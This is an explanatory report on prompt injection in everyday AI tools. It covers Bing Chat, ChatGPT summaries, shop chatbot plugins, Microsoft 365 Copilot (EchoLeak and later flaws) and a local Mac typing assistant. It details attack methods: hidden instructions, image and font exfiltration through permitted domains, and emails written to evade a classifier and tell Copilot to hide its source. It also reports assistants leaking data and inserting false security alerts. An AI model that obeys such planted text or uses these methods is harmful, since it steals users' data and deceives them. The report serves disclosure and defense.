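# Prompt injection in everyday AI tools: where ordinary users are exposed and which features widen the exposure most

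## How outside text becomes an instruction to an AI assistant

Prompt injection is a weakness of chatbots and other tools built on large language models, which are programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. It happens when a model is given text to read only as material but follows part of it as an instruction. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction addressed to AI systems, and the model follows that instruction when it writes the summary. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term, which dates from 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database.

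In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the maker's instructions, for instance to get a company's chatbot to print its confidential setup. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text is in content the user did not write, such as a web page, email, file or calendar entry, and it usually harms the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), written for the company's customers, defines prompt injection as the indirect form alone, in which a third party misleads the model.

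Other bodies use the term more loosely. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, covers any prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 wording stayed close to jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, and the 2025 version distinguishes more clearly between direct and indirect injection. Willison excludes jailbreaking from the definition because, he argues, developers who think prompt injection is a way to make a chatbot say something embarrassing tend to conclude that it isn't their problem.

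### One sequence of text

Before an assistant answers, the software around the model builds one long text, the context window, from the maker's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the assistant has fetched. These are, in Willison's phrase, "glued together" into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again.

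Databases once had a similar weakness, but programmers can now send a database its command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. David C, who directs platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that language models have no such separation. A model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish "data" from "instruction". He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness.

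Makers of AI assistants use special markers to show where the system's instructions, the user's message or a fetched page begins and ends, and they train their models to give each kind of text a different authority. An outsider who writes a web page can't normally forge these markers, but he can make his text sound like a user giving an order, and that style turns out to influence the model more than the markers do.

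Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much labels affect whose text a model treats a passage as. They built a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is treating each token as the user's text, its own reasoning or text from another source. To train it, they wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels, so that the probe could learn only the effect of the label. Then they ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning passages scored 85% as its own reasoning with the right labels and 83% with no labels. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as the user's words.

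So the wording overrode the label. The effect also matters for attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an assistant give data away, Ye and colleagues found a success rate of 2% where their probe measured the least confusion about the source and 70% where it measured the most. This correlation could have other causes, but a separate test points the same way. When the researchers reworded injected passages that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but dropping the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

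Models often ignore planted commands, sometimes because training has taught them to recognise a familiar attack. That is weaker protection than recognising where the text came from, because a reworded attack may go unrecognised. The same model can also respond differently to the same text on two occasions, so one harmless result doesn't prove that a page or an email is safe.

### An inbox summary, step by step

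Suppose two firms have emailed a woman quotes for rebuilding her kitchen, and she asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. The first firm's email has an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to leave the other firm's email out of any summary. This example is invented, but *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) lists hiding emails from a personal assistant among the possible uses of indirect injection.

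The assistant fetches the new messages, and its software assembles the context window:

| Text in the context window | Who wrote it | What the woman sees of it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and a list of what the assistant can do | The assistant's maker | Normally nothing |
| The request for a summary | The woman | All of it |
| Ordinary emails, among them the rival firm's quote | Various senders | All of it, if she opens them |
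| The first firm's quote | The first firm | All of it, if she opens it |
| The sentence in white letters | The first firm | Nothing |

The model may treat the white sentence as one more line of an email and summarize both quotes, perhaps mentioning the odd request. It may instead follow the sentence and leave the rival's quote out of the summary. It may also do something in between, such as mentioning that a second firm wrote but leaving out the price.

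If the injection works, the woman sees a summary with one quote and no error message or other sign that anything is missing. The rival's email is still unopened in her inbox, but she would notice the omission only by going through the messages herself, which is the job she gave the assistant. The first firm needed only her email address and one sentence, and it did not break into her account or learn anything about her.

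### Where the sentence can hide

Besides being written in white letters, hidden text can be too small to see or carry a style setting that stops the browser from showing it. It can also be placed in comments (notes in the page's code that browsers don't display), metadata (such as the description a page supplies for search engines), or headers (technical lines the server sends before the page). Whether any of this reaches the model depends on how a product turns a page into text, but OWASP points out that text invisible to people can still have an effect if the model processes it.

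*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and Acharya, 2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed instances of instructions to AI systems in web pages and server responses, about 70% of them in parts that a browser never displays. Site owners wrote many of these instructions, some to detect AI bots or stop them from using the site's content, so the figure does not show how many criminals are at work. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed unusual wordings and anything written inside a picture.

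Attackers can also hide instructions in pictures, because many assistants can now read them. Greshake and colleagues had some success with this in 2023 against an early image-reading model, and Willison has since highlighted a report from the security team at Brave, a browser maker, about instructions in screenshots that people cannot see but AI browsers pick up. An attacker may not need to hide the instructions, though, because someone who asks an assistant to read two hundred reviews is unlikely to read them too. OpenAI gives the example of instructions in a comment on a holiday listing or a review.

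### The demonstrations of 2023

Greshake and colleagues coined the term "indirect prompt injection" in February 2023. They tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on mock applications they built with OpenAI's models. Bing Chat could run in a sidebar of the Edge browser and read the page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in the HTML comments of pages stored on their own computers, to avoid endangering others, and the chatbot followed them.

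Several of these tests involved no theft. One instruction made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The researchers also instructed it not to give answers drawn from *The New York Times*. When asked about the newspaper, the chatbot said the paper had lost its credibility, and in one session it cited an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge as proof. The instruction did not include anything about the badge; the chatbot had searched for support by itself. The researchers did not measure how often these demonstrations worked, but they reported that many of their instructions succeeded at the first attempt.

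A second discovery, two months later, showed how an injected instruction could leak private data. When a chatbot's answer includes a picture, the answer contains only the picture's web address, and the browser fetches the picture from there as soon as the answer appears. The address can carry extra text at its end, which the server receives with the request. An injected instruction can therefore have the model write an address on the attacker's server with private information attached, and the browser sends that information to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

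Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed that text planted in a web page could make Bing Chat leak data. In the test described in his post *Bing Chat*, the text took effect as soon as the user started chatting about the page. Two exchanges later, Bing Chat loaded a picture that sent out a short summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret from further down the page. An attacker could have planted the text with just a comment or an advertisement. Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed it. His old tests then failed, apparently in part because Bing Chat now loaded pictures only from a few trusted addresses.

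ChatGPT had the same flaw for longer. Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, described a variant by Roman Samoilenko in which a website added instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, so the visitor unknowingly pasted the attack into ChatGPT. OpenAI began to address the leak in December 2023, and Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* called the fix imperfect but a step in the right direction.

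The Greshake tests and the Bing Chat leak are no longer recent. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, published in 2026, lists Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT among the products whose makers followed Microsoft with their own fixes or improvements. Later cases show which gaps vendors have closed and which new ones their products have opened. One of the new gaps, which Microsoft patched only in March 2026, allowed data theft through office documents.

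### The lethal trifecta

In 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes such thefts possible. An assistant has the trifecta when it can access private data, is exposed to content from untrusted sources, and has a way to communicate with the outside. That outbound channel can be a tool that sends messages, but it can also be an image that loads, a page that opens, or a link offered to the user.

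The woman with the kitchen has two of the three as soon as she lets an assistant read her mail, because her inbox is private and strangers can write to it. If the assistant can also send email, she has all three. OpenAI describes a possible attack in which a user asks an AI agent to deal with overnight emails, one of which contains an injection, and the agent looks for bank statements in the mailbox and sends them to the attacker.

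Willison notes that vendors have mostly responded to reported leaks by blocking the outbound channel, the route by which data leaves. Embrace The Red explains why in its discussion of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot is meant to read the user's mail and files, and some of that material will always come from other people, so the outbound channel is the only part on which a maker can realistically enforce a rule. Blocking it leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

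The trifecta is therefore a test for data theft, and it works poorly for other harms. In OpenAI's example, an assistant recommends an unsuitable apartment to a user because the listing contains an injection. No private data leaks, so closing every outbound channel would not help. The same is true of the missing kitchen quote. An assistant that can delete files or place orders could also do damage without sending the attacker anything.

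### How a stranger's text arrives

An ordinary user doesn't have to build or program anything to let outside text in. It arrives through features that are already there, or that a user can switch on in the settings:

- **Search results.** An assistant that searches the web takes in text from sites the user may never have heard of. Attackers can push a page up the rankings with the usual tricks of search marketing.
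- **Open pages.** A browser assistant, an AI feature that reads pages and in its more powerful form clicks and types for the user, can take in visitors' comments and advertisements along with the article.
- **Email.** Anyone who has the address can put text before an assistant that reads the inbox. A chatbot gets this access through a connector, a setting that lets it read, and sometimes change, another account.
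- **Calendar invitations.** The sender writes the title and the description, and an assistant may read both when the user asks what is on today.
- **Shared files.** A document from a colleague or a customer can contain text that the colleague or customer never noticed.
- **Links and copied text.** A pre-filled link opens an assistant with a prompt already written into it. Text copied from a website can bring along additions, as in Samoilenko's attack.
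- **Stored memories.** Many assistants keep notes about a user and add them to later conversations. In a mock application, Greshake and colleagues had an injection save part of itself in such notes; when the user later asked the assistant to recall the last conversation, the instruction took effect again.

These routes require different actions from the victim. Instructions planted in an email or invitation can take effect when the user asks the assistant an everyday question. Security researchers call such an attack zero-click if the victim doesn't have to do anything unusual. A pre-filled link is a one-click attack because the victim has to open it. A user's exposure also depends on the combination of who can put text before the assistant, what the assistant can access and what it can do. The same planted sentence that spoils a summary in a plain chatbot may cause one with a connected mailbox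 to send a message.

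## Chatbots that read web pages for the user

A chatbot that summarises a web page doesn't need access to the user's mail or files, and it can't buy or delete anything. But the user reads its answer instead of the page, and in May 2026 a security researcher showed that whoever wrote the page could put a false security warning into that answer.

### A false alert in ChatGPT's own window

*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, describes tests by Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti. The name combines ChatGPT with phishing, which means luring people to a fake page to get their passwords or money. Ahmeti opened a page in the Firefox browser and chose the option to have ChatGPT summarise it. Firefox sent the page's text to ChatGPT, which answered in its usual window.

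Ahmeti's first test page was a README, the introductory page for a project on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work. He had added a layout instruction requiring every summary to be followed by a notice about the reader's account. ChatGPT summarised the project properly, then warned that someone had added a new device to the account and gave a link to click. The link led to an address that stood in for an attacker's site.

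Besides the prompt injection, the attack depends on a weakness in the software that displays ChatGPT's answers, which made the result look official. Models write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that uses brackets to mark links and pictures, and chatgpt.com turns those marks into working links and visible pictures. According to Permiso, it also did this for addresses taken from the summarised page, with no sign to the reader that they came from there.

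In a second test, the notice contained a QR code instead of a link. On a computer, a reader can hold the pointer over a link to see where it goes, and the browser may block a known phishing site. A password manager fills in saved passwords only on the sites they belong to, so an empty password field is another warning sign. None of these checks applies to a QR code, because the reader scans it with a phone. Many phone cameras show part of the address before opening it, which gives some protection, but less than on the computer.

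Permiso found the same behaviour on an ordinary web page that it hosted itself, so the problem is not specific to GitHub. Permiso also says that Firefox is not at fault and that other browser tools could have the same problem if they display a page's links and pictures without marking their source. The post shows that the attack can work but gives no success rate, so ChatGPT users can't judge from it how likely a planted notice is to appear.

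### What a loaded picture gives away

The pictures are a risk even if the reader clicks nothing, because the browser loads them automatically. If a picture is stored on the attacker's server, that server receives the reader's IP address, which usually reveals their internet provider and rough location. It also receives a description of the browser, the exact time, and sometimes the address of the page that requested the picture. Permiso confirmed this with a picture behind a shortened web address.

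Bing Chat leaked conversations by this same route in 2023, but Permiso's tests exposed only the technical details sent with any request for a picture, and no text from the user's conversation.

Every website a person visits receives most of these details, so an attacker who runs the page has the reader's network address before ChatGPT is involved. An attacker learns more from the picture when the page is on someone else's site, such as GitHub, where he can't see the visitor logs. The picture also confirms that the reader had ChatGPT summarise the page. Permiso suggests that an attacker could use this to check that a particular target had read a page, and then prepare a more personal attack. For most readers, the false alert is the larger danger.

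### OpenAI's response

Ahmeti reported the problem on 29 April 2026 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports for OpenAI. The next day OpenAI marked it "Not Reproducible" because the report lacked the details needed to repeat the test. He sent a fuller version with screenshots on 1 May. It was first classed as "Not Applicable" and then, the same day, as a duplicate of an earlier report. On 7 May he asked for the wider consequences to be considered. Permiso published three weeks later.

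A duplicate label normally means that the company already has the issue on file, so it isn't a denial, but it doesn't show whether a fix is under way. The Russian security magazine Хакер's *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026) reports that Ahmeti asked how his finding differed from the earlier one and got no answer, and that the flaw was still open when Permiso published. The Hacker News (2026), which covered the disclosure at the time, mentions no fix either. OpenAI may have since changed the behaviour without announcing it, so the flaw's current status is uncertain.

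OpenAI could close much of this gap even if the model remained as easy to mislead. It could stop loading pictures from unfamiliar addresses, as Microsoft did for Bing Chat, and label links that come from the summarised page. An attacker could still plant a warning, but it would appear as plain text or under a label that gave its origin.

### The reader's trust does the rest

ChatGPhish needs no connected account because the reader already has what the attacker wants, so disconnecting a mailbox or calendar doesn't remove the risk. In these tests, ChatGPT did not know the reader's password and could not log in anywhere. A reader who believes the warning, follows the link and types the password into a fake login page gives it directly to the attacker. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) also reports that the attack does not break into ChatGPT itself.

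Permiso argues that the warning is more convincing inside ChatGPT than it would be on the page. A stranger's email has to get past spam filters and a reader who has probably been warned about suspicious messages, whereas the reader asked for the summary and chose the service that wrote it. That is plausible, but Permiso tested software, not people. Some readers would surely wonder why an account notice appeared under the summary of a software project. Settling this would require showing the same false alert to comparable groups of people, on a web page and in a chatbot's answer, and counting how many followed the link.

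The available evidence on trust is thin and indirect. *ChatGPT Among Top 10 Most Impersonated Brands in Phishing Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ChatGPT entered the security company Check Point's top ten for the first time. In October 2026, *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing malware* (Keverenge, 2026) described a campaign that the security company Huntress had found on the real ChatGPT site. The attackers had used a feature for publishing customised versions of ChatGPT to create one called "Plus 5.6". It sent visitors to a fake security check that tricked them into running a command that could install malware with access to their files, webcam and microphone.

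Neither case involves prompt injection. They suggest that criminals expect people to trust the ChatGPT name, but they don't show how often readers believe a warning in a summary.

BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in AI agent, had a similar flaw, but the lure was a normal-looking article instead of a login page. According to The Hacker News, hidden instructions in the article led to a summary that misled users into approving an authorisation step. BrowserOS fixed the flaw in version 0.32.0.

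Ahmeti, quoted in Хакер, advises treating everything an AI generates as potentially untrusted. Few people could keep this up, since they would have to read every page as well as its summary. A narrower defense against the false alert is to ignore any account warning inside an answer and check the account by opening the service's site or app directly.

That habit doesn't help when the planted instruction changes the summary itself, as in the Bing Chat tests of 2023. A seller could try to make the chatbot leave out a product's faults, and the answer would contain no strange link or request to alert the reader.

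### Chat assistants on shop websites

On shop websites, people also come across page-reading chatbots that they never chose. Many small businesses add a chatbot with a plugin, a ready-made component that connects the site to a commercial language model. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examined 17 such plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in a public archive of web pages from August 2024. The researchers installed each plugin on their own test site, filled the site with product pages and monitored the traffic between the visitor's browser and the chatbot.

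Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 of the sites, relied on the visitor's browser to send the earlier messages with every new question and never checked that they were genuine. A visitor with some technical skill could therefore forge earlier messages from the chatbot. In seven of the eight, the visitor could also add false standing instructions, which the model treats as coming from the site's owner.

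This is direct injection, and it harms the shop first. To see how much the flaw mattered, Kaya and colleagues tried to get the confidential instructions of chatbots on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for them worked in 1% of cases, while a forged message worked in 55% or 56%, depending on whose message it imitated.

The figure of 8,000 sites may overstate the number of working chatbots, because it counts pages that contained a plugin's code. When the researchers checked 200 sites from their full list by hand, only 125 had a working chatbot. The developer of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the 8,000, fixed the flaw by December 2024, two months after the researchers reported it. The second most popular plugin now records a warning when it detects forged messages but still accepts them, because some customers' set-ups rely on changing the chat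 history. The study reports no fix for the other six. Usage was also growing, and by April 2025 the seven unrepaired plugins were on roughly 5,700 sites.

### Reviews as a way in

The other weakness the study describes matters more to ordinary shoppers. Fifteen plugins can copy text from the shop's own pages so the chatbot can answer questions about the products. They copy whatever is visible, which may include customer reviews. Anyone who can post a review may then be able to get text into the chatbot's input, which makes this indirect injection.

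Kaya and colleagues studied real shopping sites without planting anything on them. They randomly picked 100 shops with working chatbots that ran on the most popular plugin, and found that 36 displayed reviews or comments on their product pages. When they asked those 36 chatbots about particular complaints, 13 answered with details that could only have come from the reviews.

This is the source of the study's 13% figure, which applies to shops with one plugin. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone means the true share could be from about 8% to 21%. The figure may also be too low, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. It doesn't mean that anyone had attacked these shops. A shopper may want to hear what other customers thought, so including reviews is a problem only when the model follows instructions in a review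 instead of reporting what it says.

The plugins often make prompt injection more likely to succeed. Seven of them passed copied pages to the model as if the site's owner had written them as instructions, which undermines the model's training to give outside text less authority. The researchers told the makers of the two most popular plugins about the risk from reviews, but neither had acted by the time the study was published.

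### What each kind of chatbot exposes

An outsider can change the answer a user reads by planting text on a page the chatbot reads. Kaya and colleagues tested this by planting a review on a copy of a water-bottle shop, meant to make the chatbot search for a rival brand and show the results. They tried 11 models, ten times in each configuration. With the weakest set of owner's instructions, the attack worked in about 40% of runs when the plugin attached the review to those instructions, and in 13% when it labelled the review as outside material. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the difference shows how much a plugin's design can matter.

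A poisoned review can also last longer than a poisoned summary. ChatGPhish affects someone who asks for a summary of one particular page, while a review may stay in the chatbot's stored material and influence its answers to every later shopper who asks about that product. Most of the plugins don't show the shop's owner which stored text went into an answer, so the owner may struggle to find the cause of a complaint.

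The two differ more in the data they expose. Permiso's tests revealed technical details about the reader, who had to be deceived before losing anything more valuable. Some live shop chatbots gave out email addresses and past customer service exchanges. Kaya and colleagues blame this on how owners load their own data into the chatbot, since the plugin has no tool to filter out private details. This puts the shop's customers at risk, including some who may never have used the chatbot.

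Only the shop chatbot gives an attacker a way towards the site's own systems. The most popular plugin began to offer tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 of its chatbots with at least one tool switched on. In a simulation, they tried to make a tool that notifies staff in Slack, a workplace messaging service, post a malicious link to the whole company. Even when sent as an ordinary visitor's message, with no forged history, the attack succeeded every time with the three Google models, in 33% to 40% of runs with the three Anthropic models, and in at most 2% with the five OpenAI models. Stricter general instructions for the chatbot did not reliably help, but adding rules about the tool cut success rates by 40% to 75%.

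Forty-two of the 144 chatbots had tools built by the site's own developers. Their descriptions suggested that some could look up orders, query databases or help recover passwords. Kaya and colleagues did not test these tools because doing so could have changed something on a real site.

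## Office assistants that read emails and shared documents

A false alert in a page summary works only if the reader believes it. An assistant built into office software gives an attacker another way, because it can already open the user's mail and files. The best-documented cases concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word, Excel and Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. When an employee asks Copilot something, it can draw on the employee's mailbox, stored documents, the company's internal sites and Teams chats. Although only employees can ask it questions, anyone can email an employee and so add text that Copilot may read.

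### EchoLeak: an email that waits for a question

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot send out private data without the victim clicking anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), by the head of the research team, explains the attack.

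The email first had to get past a classifier, a program Microsoft uses to keep injected instructions away from Copilot's model. The researchers worded the instructions as if they were meant for the recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier let them through. Ravia thinks such emails are inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. Many genuine emails also ask someone to collect information.

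Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. For each question, its software searches the mailbox for passages that seem relevant and adds only those to the context window, so a short email about one subject would come up only when the victim asked about that subject. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on common office matters, such as leave of absence and the induction of new staff, and repeated the instructions in each section. They did not know how Copilot's search worked, but assumed that it would split a long email and index the parts separately. In their test, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no figure for how often.

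The victim might therefore ask about leave rules days after the email arrived, perhaps without ever opening it. The context window would then hold the question, the company documents that answer it and the attacker's email. Following the email's instructions, the model picked out the most sensitive information there and added it to the end of a web address. Loading a picture from that address then sent the data out, as in the Bing Chat leak of 2023.

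Microsoft had two protections against this kind of leak. The first removed outside links and pictures from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual Markdown notation, and the researchers used a less common one that gives the address separately, further down. The second was a Content Security Policy, a list of addresses from which a page may load pictures, fonts and other resources. The researchers' server was not on the list, but many Microsoft addresses were, including one for a Teams service that would fetch any web address it received. The researchers put their server's address inside a request to that service. The browser sent the request to Microsoft, as the list allowed, and Microsoft's service passed the stolen data on to the researchers' server.

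The email also contained an instruction never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot would not list it as a source. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study, that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken picture or link.

Ravia describes the attack as taking whatever was in the context window, which could include the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched. What leaked therefore depended partly on what the victim had asked Copilot.

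Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, according to Reddy and Gujral. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the company said that nobody had exploited it and that users did not need to do anything. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, reproduces a 14 June 2025 entry in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation.

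Two years before EchoLeak, Bing Chat sent parts of a conversation to Rehberger's server. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection weaponised to steal data from an AI product in actual use, and in describing earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Ravia's narrower claim holds up better: earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page, or could take only limited data, whereas EchoLeak needed just an email and an ordinary question. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

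Aim Security has given two different answers on whether a company could have protected itself. Its Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore emails from outside the company, but Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Either way, an individual employee would not normally control that setting.

### A greeting typed beside a shared document

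Johann Rehberger, who found the Bing Chat leak, presented a newer attack on Copilot (CVE-2026-24299) at the DEF CON security conference in Singapore in 2026. In the main demonstration on his blog, Embrace The Red, someone shares a Word document with the victim, who opens it and types "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot reads the greeting together with the document, which contains planted instructions. It then searches the victim's mailbox for an email with the subject "The Code", writes a small web page and opens a preview of that page. The preview loads a font from Rehberger's server, and the font's address contains the text of the email.

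Here the attacker chose what Copilot should look for, rather than taking what it had already fetched, as in EchoLeak. The greeting gave Copilot no reason to search the mailbox. Rehberger used an email as his example, but he says the attack could reach Teams messages and basically anything else the user can open.

The preview was a new feature that he first noticed in September or October 2025. It let Copilot display HTML, the code used to write web pages, as a finished page inside the chat. It seemed safe because Copilot's software stripped ordinary pictures out of the page, and because users saw the code first and had to switch to the preview by hand.

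Rehberger got past the first obstacle with Copilot's help. He asked it for a page that loaded outside content in as many ways as possible. A background picture worked when it was defined in the style sheet, the part of a page that sets its appearance. He later found that fonts worked more widely. If a page uses a font that isn't installed on the reader's computer, it can give an address from which the browser downloads it. This works as well as a picture for stealing data, and the attacker's server doesn't have to supply a real font, because the data has already arrived in the address.

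The second obstacle was weaker still, because Copilot reliably opened the preview once Rehberger added a request for it to the planted text. The victim then only had to use Copilot normally, which is why Rehberger counts the attack as zero-click.

### Why Word, Excel and the web app differed

Each page that displays Copilot has its own Content Security Policy. Word Online, Excel Online, the file-sharing service SharePoint and Copilot's own chat page each have a different list of permitted addresses, so a picture that one page blocked could load on another, even though the user seemed to be talking to the same assistant. Rehberger noticed this on 20 October 2025, four days after his first report to Microsoft.

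The lists were also long and, according to Embrace The Red, included Microsoft's test systems, entries containing employees' user names, and a hosting domain where Microsoft's customers can have their own addresses. Rehberger considered mapping the lists to find a gap in each one, but didn't need to because the rules for fonts were looser than those for pictures. He showed the font attack in Word on the desktop, Word Online and Excel Online.

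Users have no practical way to see these differences. Someone who has read that Copilot blocks outside pictures can't tell whether the version they are using does, or whether it also blocks outside fonts. Features also differ between versions. Outlook's Copilot had no memory when Rehberger last checked, but in other versions he planted false memories through documents, a separate flaw that Microsoft reported fixed in December 2025.

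Rehberger reported the data theft on 16 October 2025. Microsoft confirmed on 12 November that it could reproduce the attack and paid him a reward in December. It began to roll out a fix on 25 February 2026 and marked the case as fixed on 5 March, 140 days after his report. GCVE (2026) lists the flaw as being in a hosted service, so Microsoft could repair it without users installing anything.

The flaw is not known to have been used against real victims. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), a page in a vulnerability tracker, gives Microsoft's status as "Not Exploited", and CISA's entry of 21 March records no exploitation. That entry was made two days after the flaw became public, so it doesn't cover what came later, although the fix was in place by then. A victim would have had little to notice or report, but Microsoft runs the service and was better placed to find traces of an attack.

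The official severity scores are a poor guide to what an attacker could have read. On a standard scale from 0 to 10, Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 and Rehberger's newer attack 5.3, yet both flaws got the highest rating for loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also labelled Rehberger's attack "Critical", the top grade on its separate severity scale. Part of the gap in scores comes from Microsoft's judgement that only Rehberger's attack needed action by the user. In practice, victims of either attack had to ask Copilot something, though victims of Rehberger's also had to open a document.

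### Enforcing a rule on the outbound channel

Both attacks began when a model followed a stranger's text. Rehberger does not expect Microsoft or anyone else to eliminate that, so he looks for a rule that makers can enforce on the outbound channel. A classifier or better training can make an injection less likely to succeed, but the outcome still depends on the wording, as the EchoLeak email showed. Ordinary software can enforce a rule about which addresses a window may contact, and the result is the same however persuasive the planted text is.

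Microsoft could enforce the rule but had not enforced it well. EchoLeak sent data out through a permitted Microsoft service that would contact any server, and the font got through because the list of permitted sources was too broad. Rehberger warns that Content Security Policies are not a reliable boundary in Copilot.

Rehberger recommends a stricter check that Google and OpenAI have adopted, under which an assistant may load an address on its own only if the company's search index already contains it. An address that ends in the text of a private email would not normally be in any index. He says the check can still let small amounts of data through. When he wrote in 2026, he did not think Copilot had such a check.

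New features can also give attackers new ways to extract data. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork exfiltrates files* (2026) describes an attack on a Copilot agent that carries out tasks across a user's Microsoft 365 account. The injection came from a poisoned skill, a set of instructions that extends what the agent can do. The agent needed approval for other sensitive actions, but it could send emails and Teams messages to its own user without asking. Opening one of these messages could trigger a request to the attacker's server, and files left the account this way in PromptArmor's demonstration. It is unclear whether Microsoft has since fixed this.

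Another approach is to keep outsiders' text away from private data. Ravia sees the central fault in EchoLeak as allowing an email from outside the company to direct the model's use of internal documents. Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot should never combine outside text and internal documents in one context window, and they accept that it might then miss relevant information. This would be a major drawback in ordinary work, where people want to compare a customer's email with the contract. Reddy and Gujral also suggest labeling outside text, but in experiments by Ye and colleagues the style of a passage outweighed its label, which gives little reason to rely on labels alone.

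To stop Rehberger's attack, the separation would have to cover shared documents as well as mail. Users expect Copilot to read a document they have open in Word, so the software would have to allow this but block any mailbox search they had not asked for.

### Alerts and links in email summaries

CVE-2026-26133 became public in the same month as Rehberger's flaw and involves a far more casual action, asking for a summary of an email. Andi Ahmeti, the researcher behind ChatGPhish, reported it to Microsoft on 23 January 2026. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published on 12 March, describes his tests of Outlook's Summarize button, the Copilot pane beside an Outlook message, and Copilot in Teams.

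In Permiso's simplest test, Copilot detected an obvious command in an email and refused to write a summary. When the command came at the end of a longer, more natural email, Outlook's summary button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The Copilot pane in Outlook usually ignored the command or refused, but it complied in some cases, depending on the email program. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and then add what the attacker wanted. Permiso does not report how many times it tested each feature, so this ranking is only a rough guide.

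Ahmeti used this to make a summary end with a security alert and a link, as he later did with ChatGPT and web pages. He could also target the user's other data, because Copilot has access to it. In one test, the user asked only for a summary of an email, and Copilot replied that it would look up the last two Teams messages with a particular colleague. Permiso reports that in some cases such data ended up in the link in the summary.

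No data had left the company at that point. The user still had to click the link, which makes this a one-click attack. Permiso says theft is not guaranteed. It depends on what Copilot is allowed to open and whether the company's security software checks links. But the victim would not have to copy or type anything confidential, because the link, which looks like a button for securing an account, would already contain the messages in its address.

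Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days, began to release changes on 17 February 2026 and told Permiso on 11 March that all the affected products had them. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26133 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* states that the fix requires action by customers. GCVE (2026) lists affected older versions of Outlook for Mac and of 19 phone and tablet apps, including Word, Excel, Teams and the Edge browser. For Outlook, the first safe version is 5.2605. Many phones install updates automatically, but someone who has turned this off and has not updated since early 2026 may still be running an affected version.

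There is no known attack on real users here either. On 16 March 2026, CISA recorded no exploitation, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) shows that Microsoft rated future exploitation "Less Likely".

### A typing assistant that runs on the user's own Mac

All of these leaks passed through a service that Microsoft runs on its own servers. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* tested in 2026 whether a model on the user's own computer would be safer. The test used Cotypist, a Mac program that suggests the next words as a person types in any application and runs its model entirely on the computer.

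Brave's researchers placed an instruction in a local document and then used Cotypist while writing about the weather in London. It suggested the word "BANANA". Instructions in the document could also make it show the user's login details as suggested text. The instruction reached the model through the context window, as in Copilot. Brave adds that local models are usually less powerful, so they may be worse at recognising malicious instructions.

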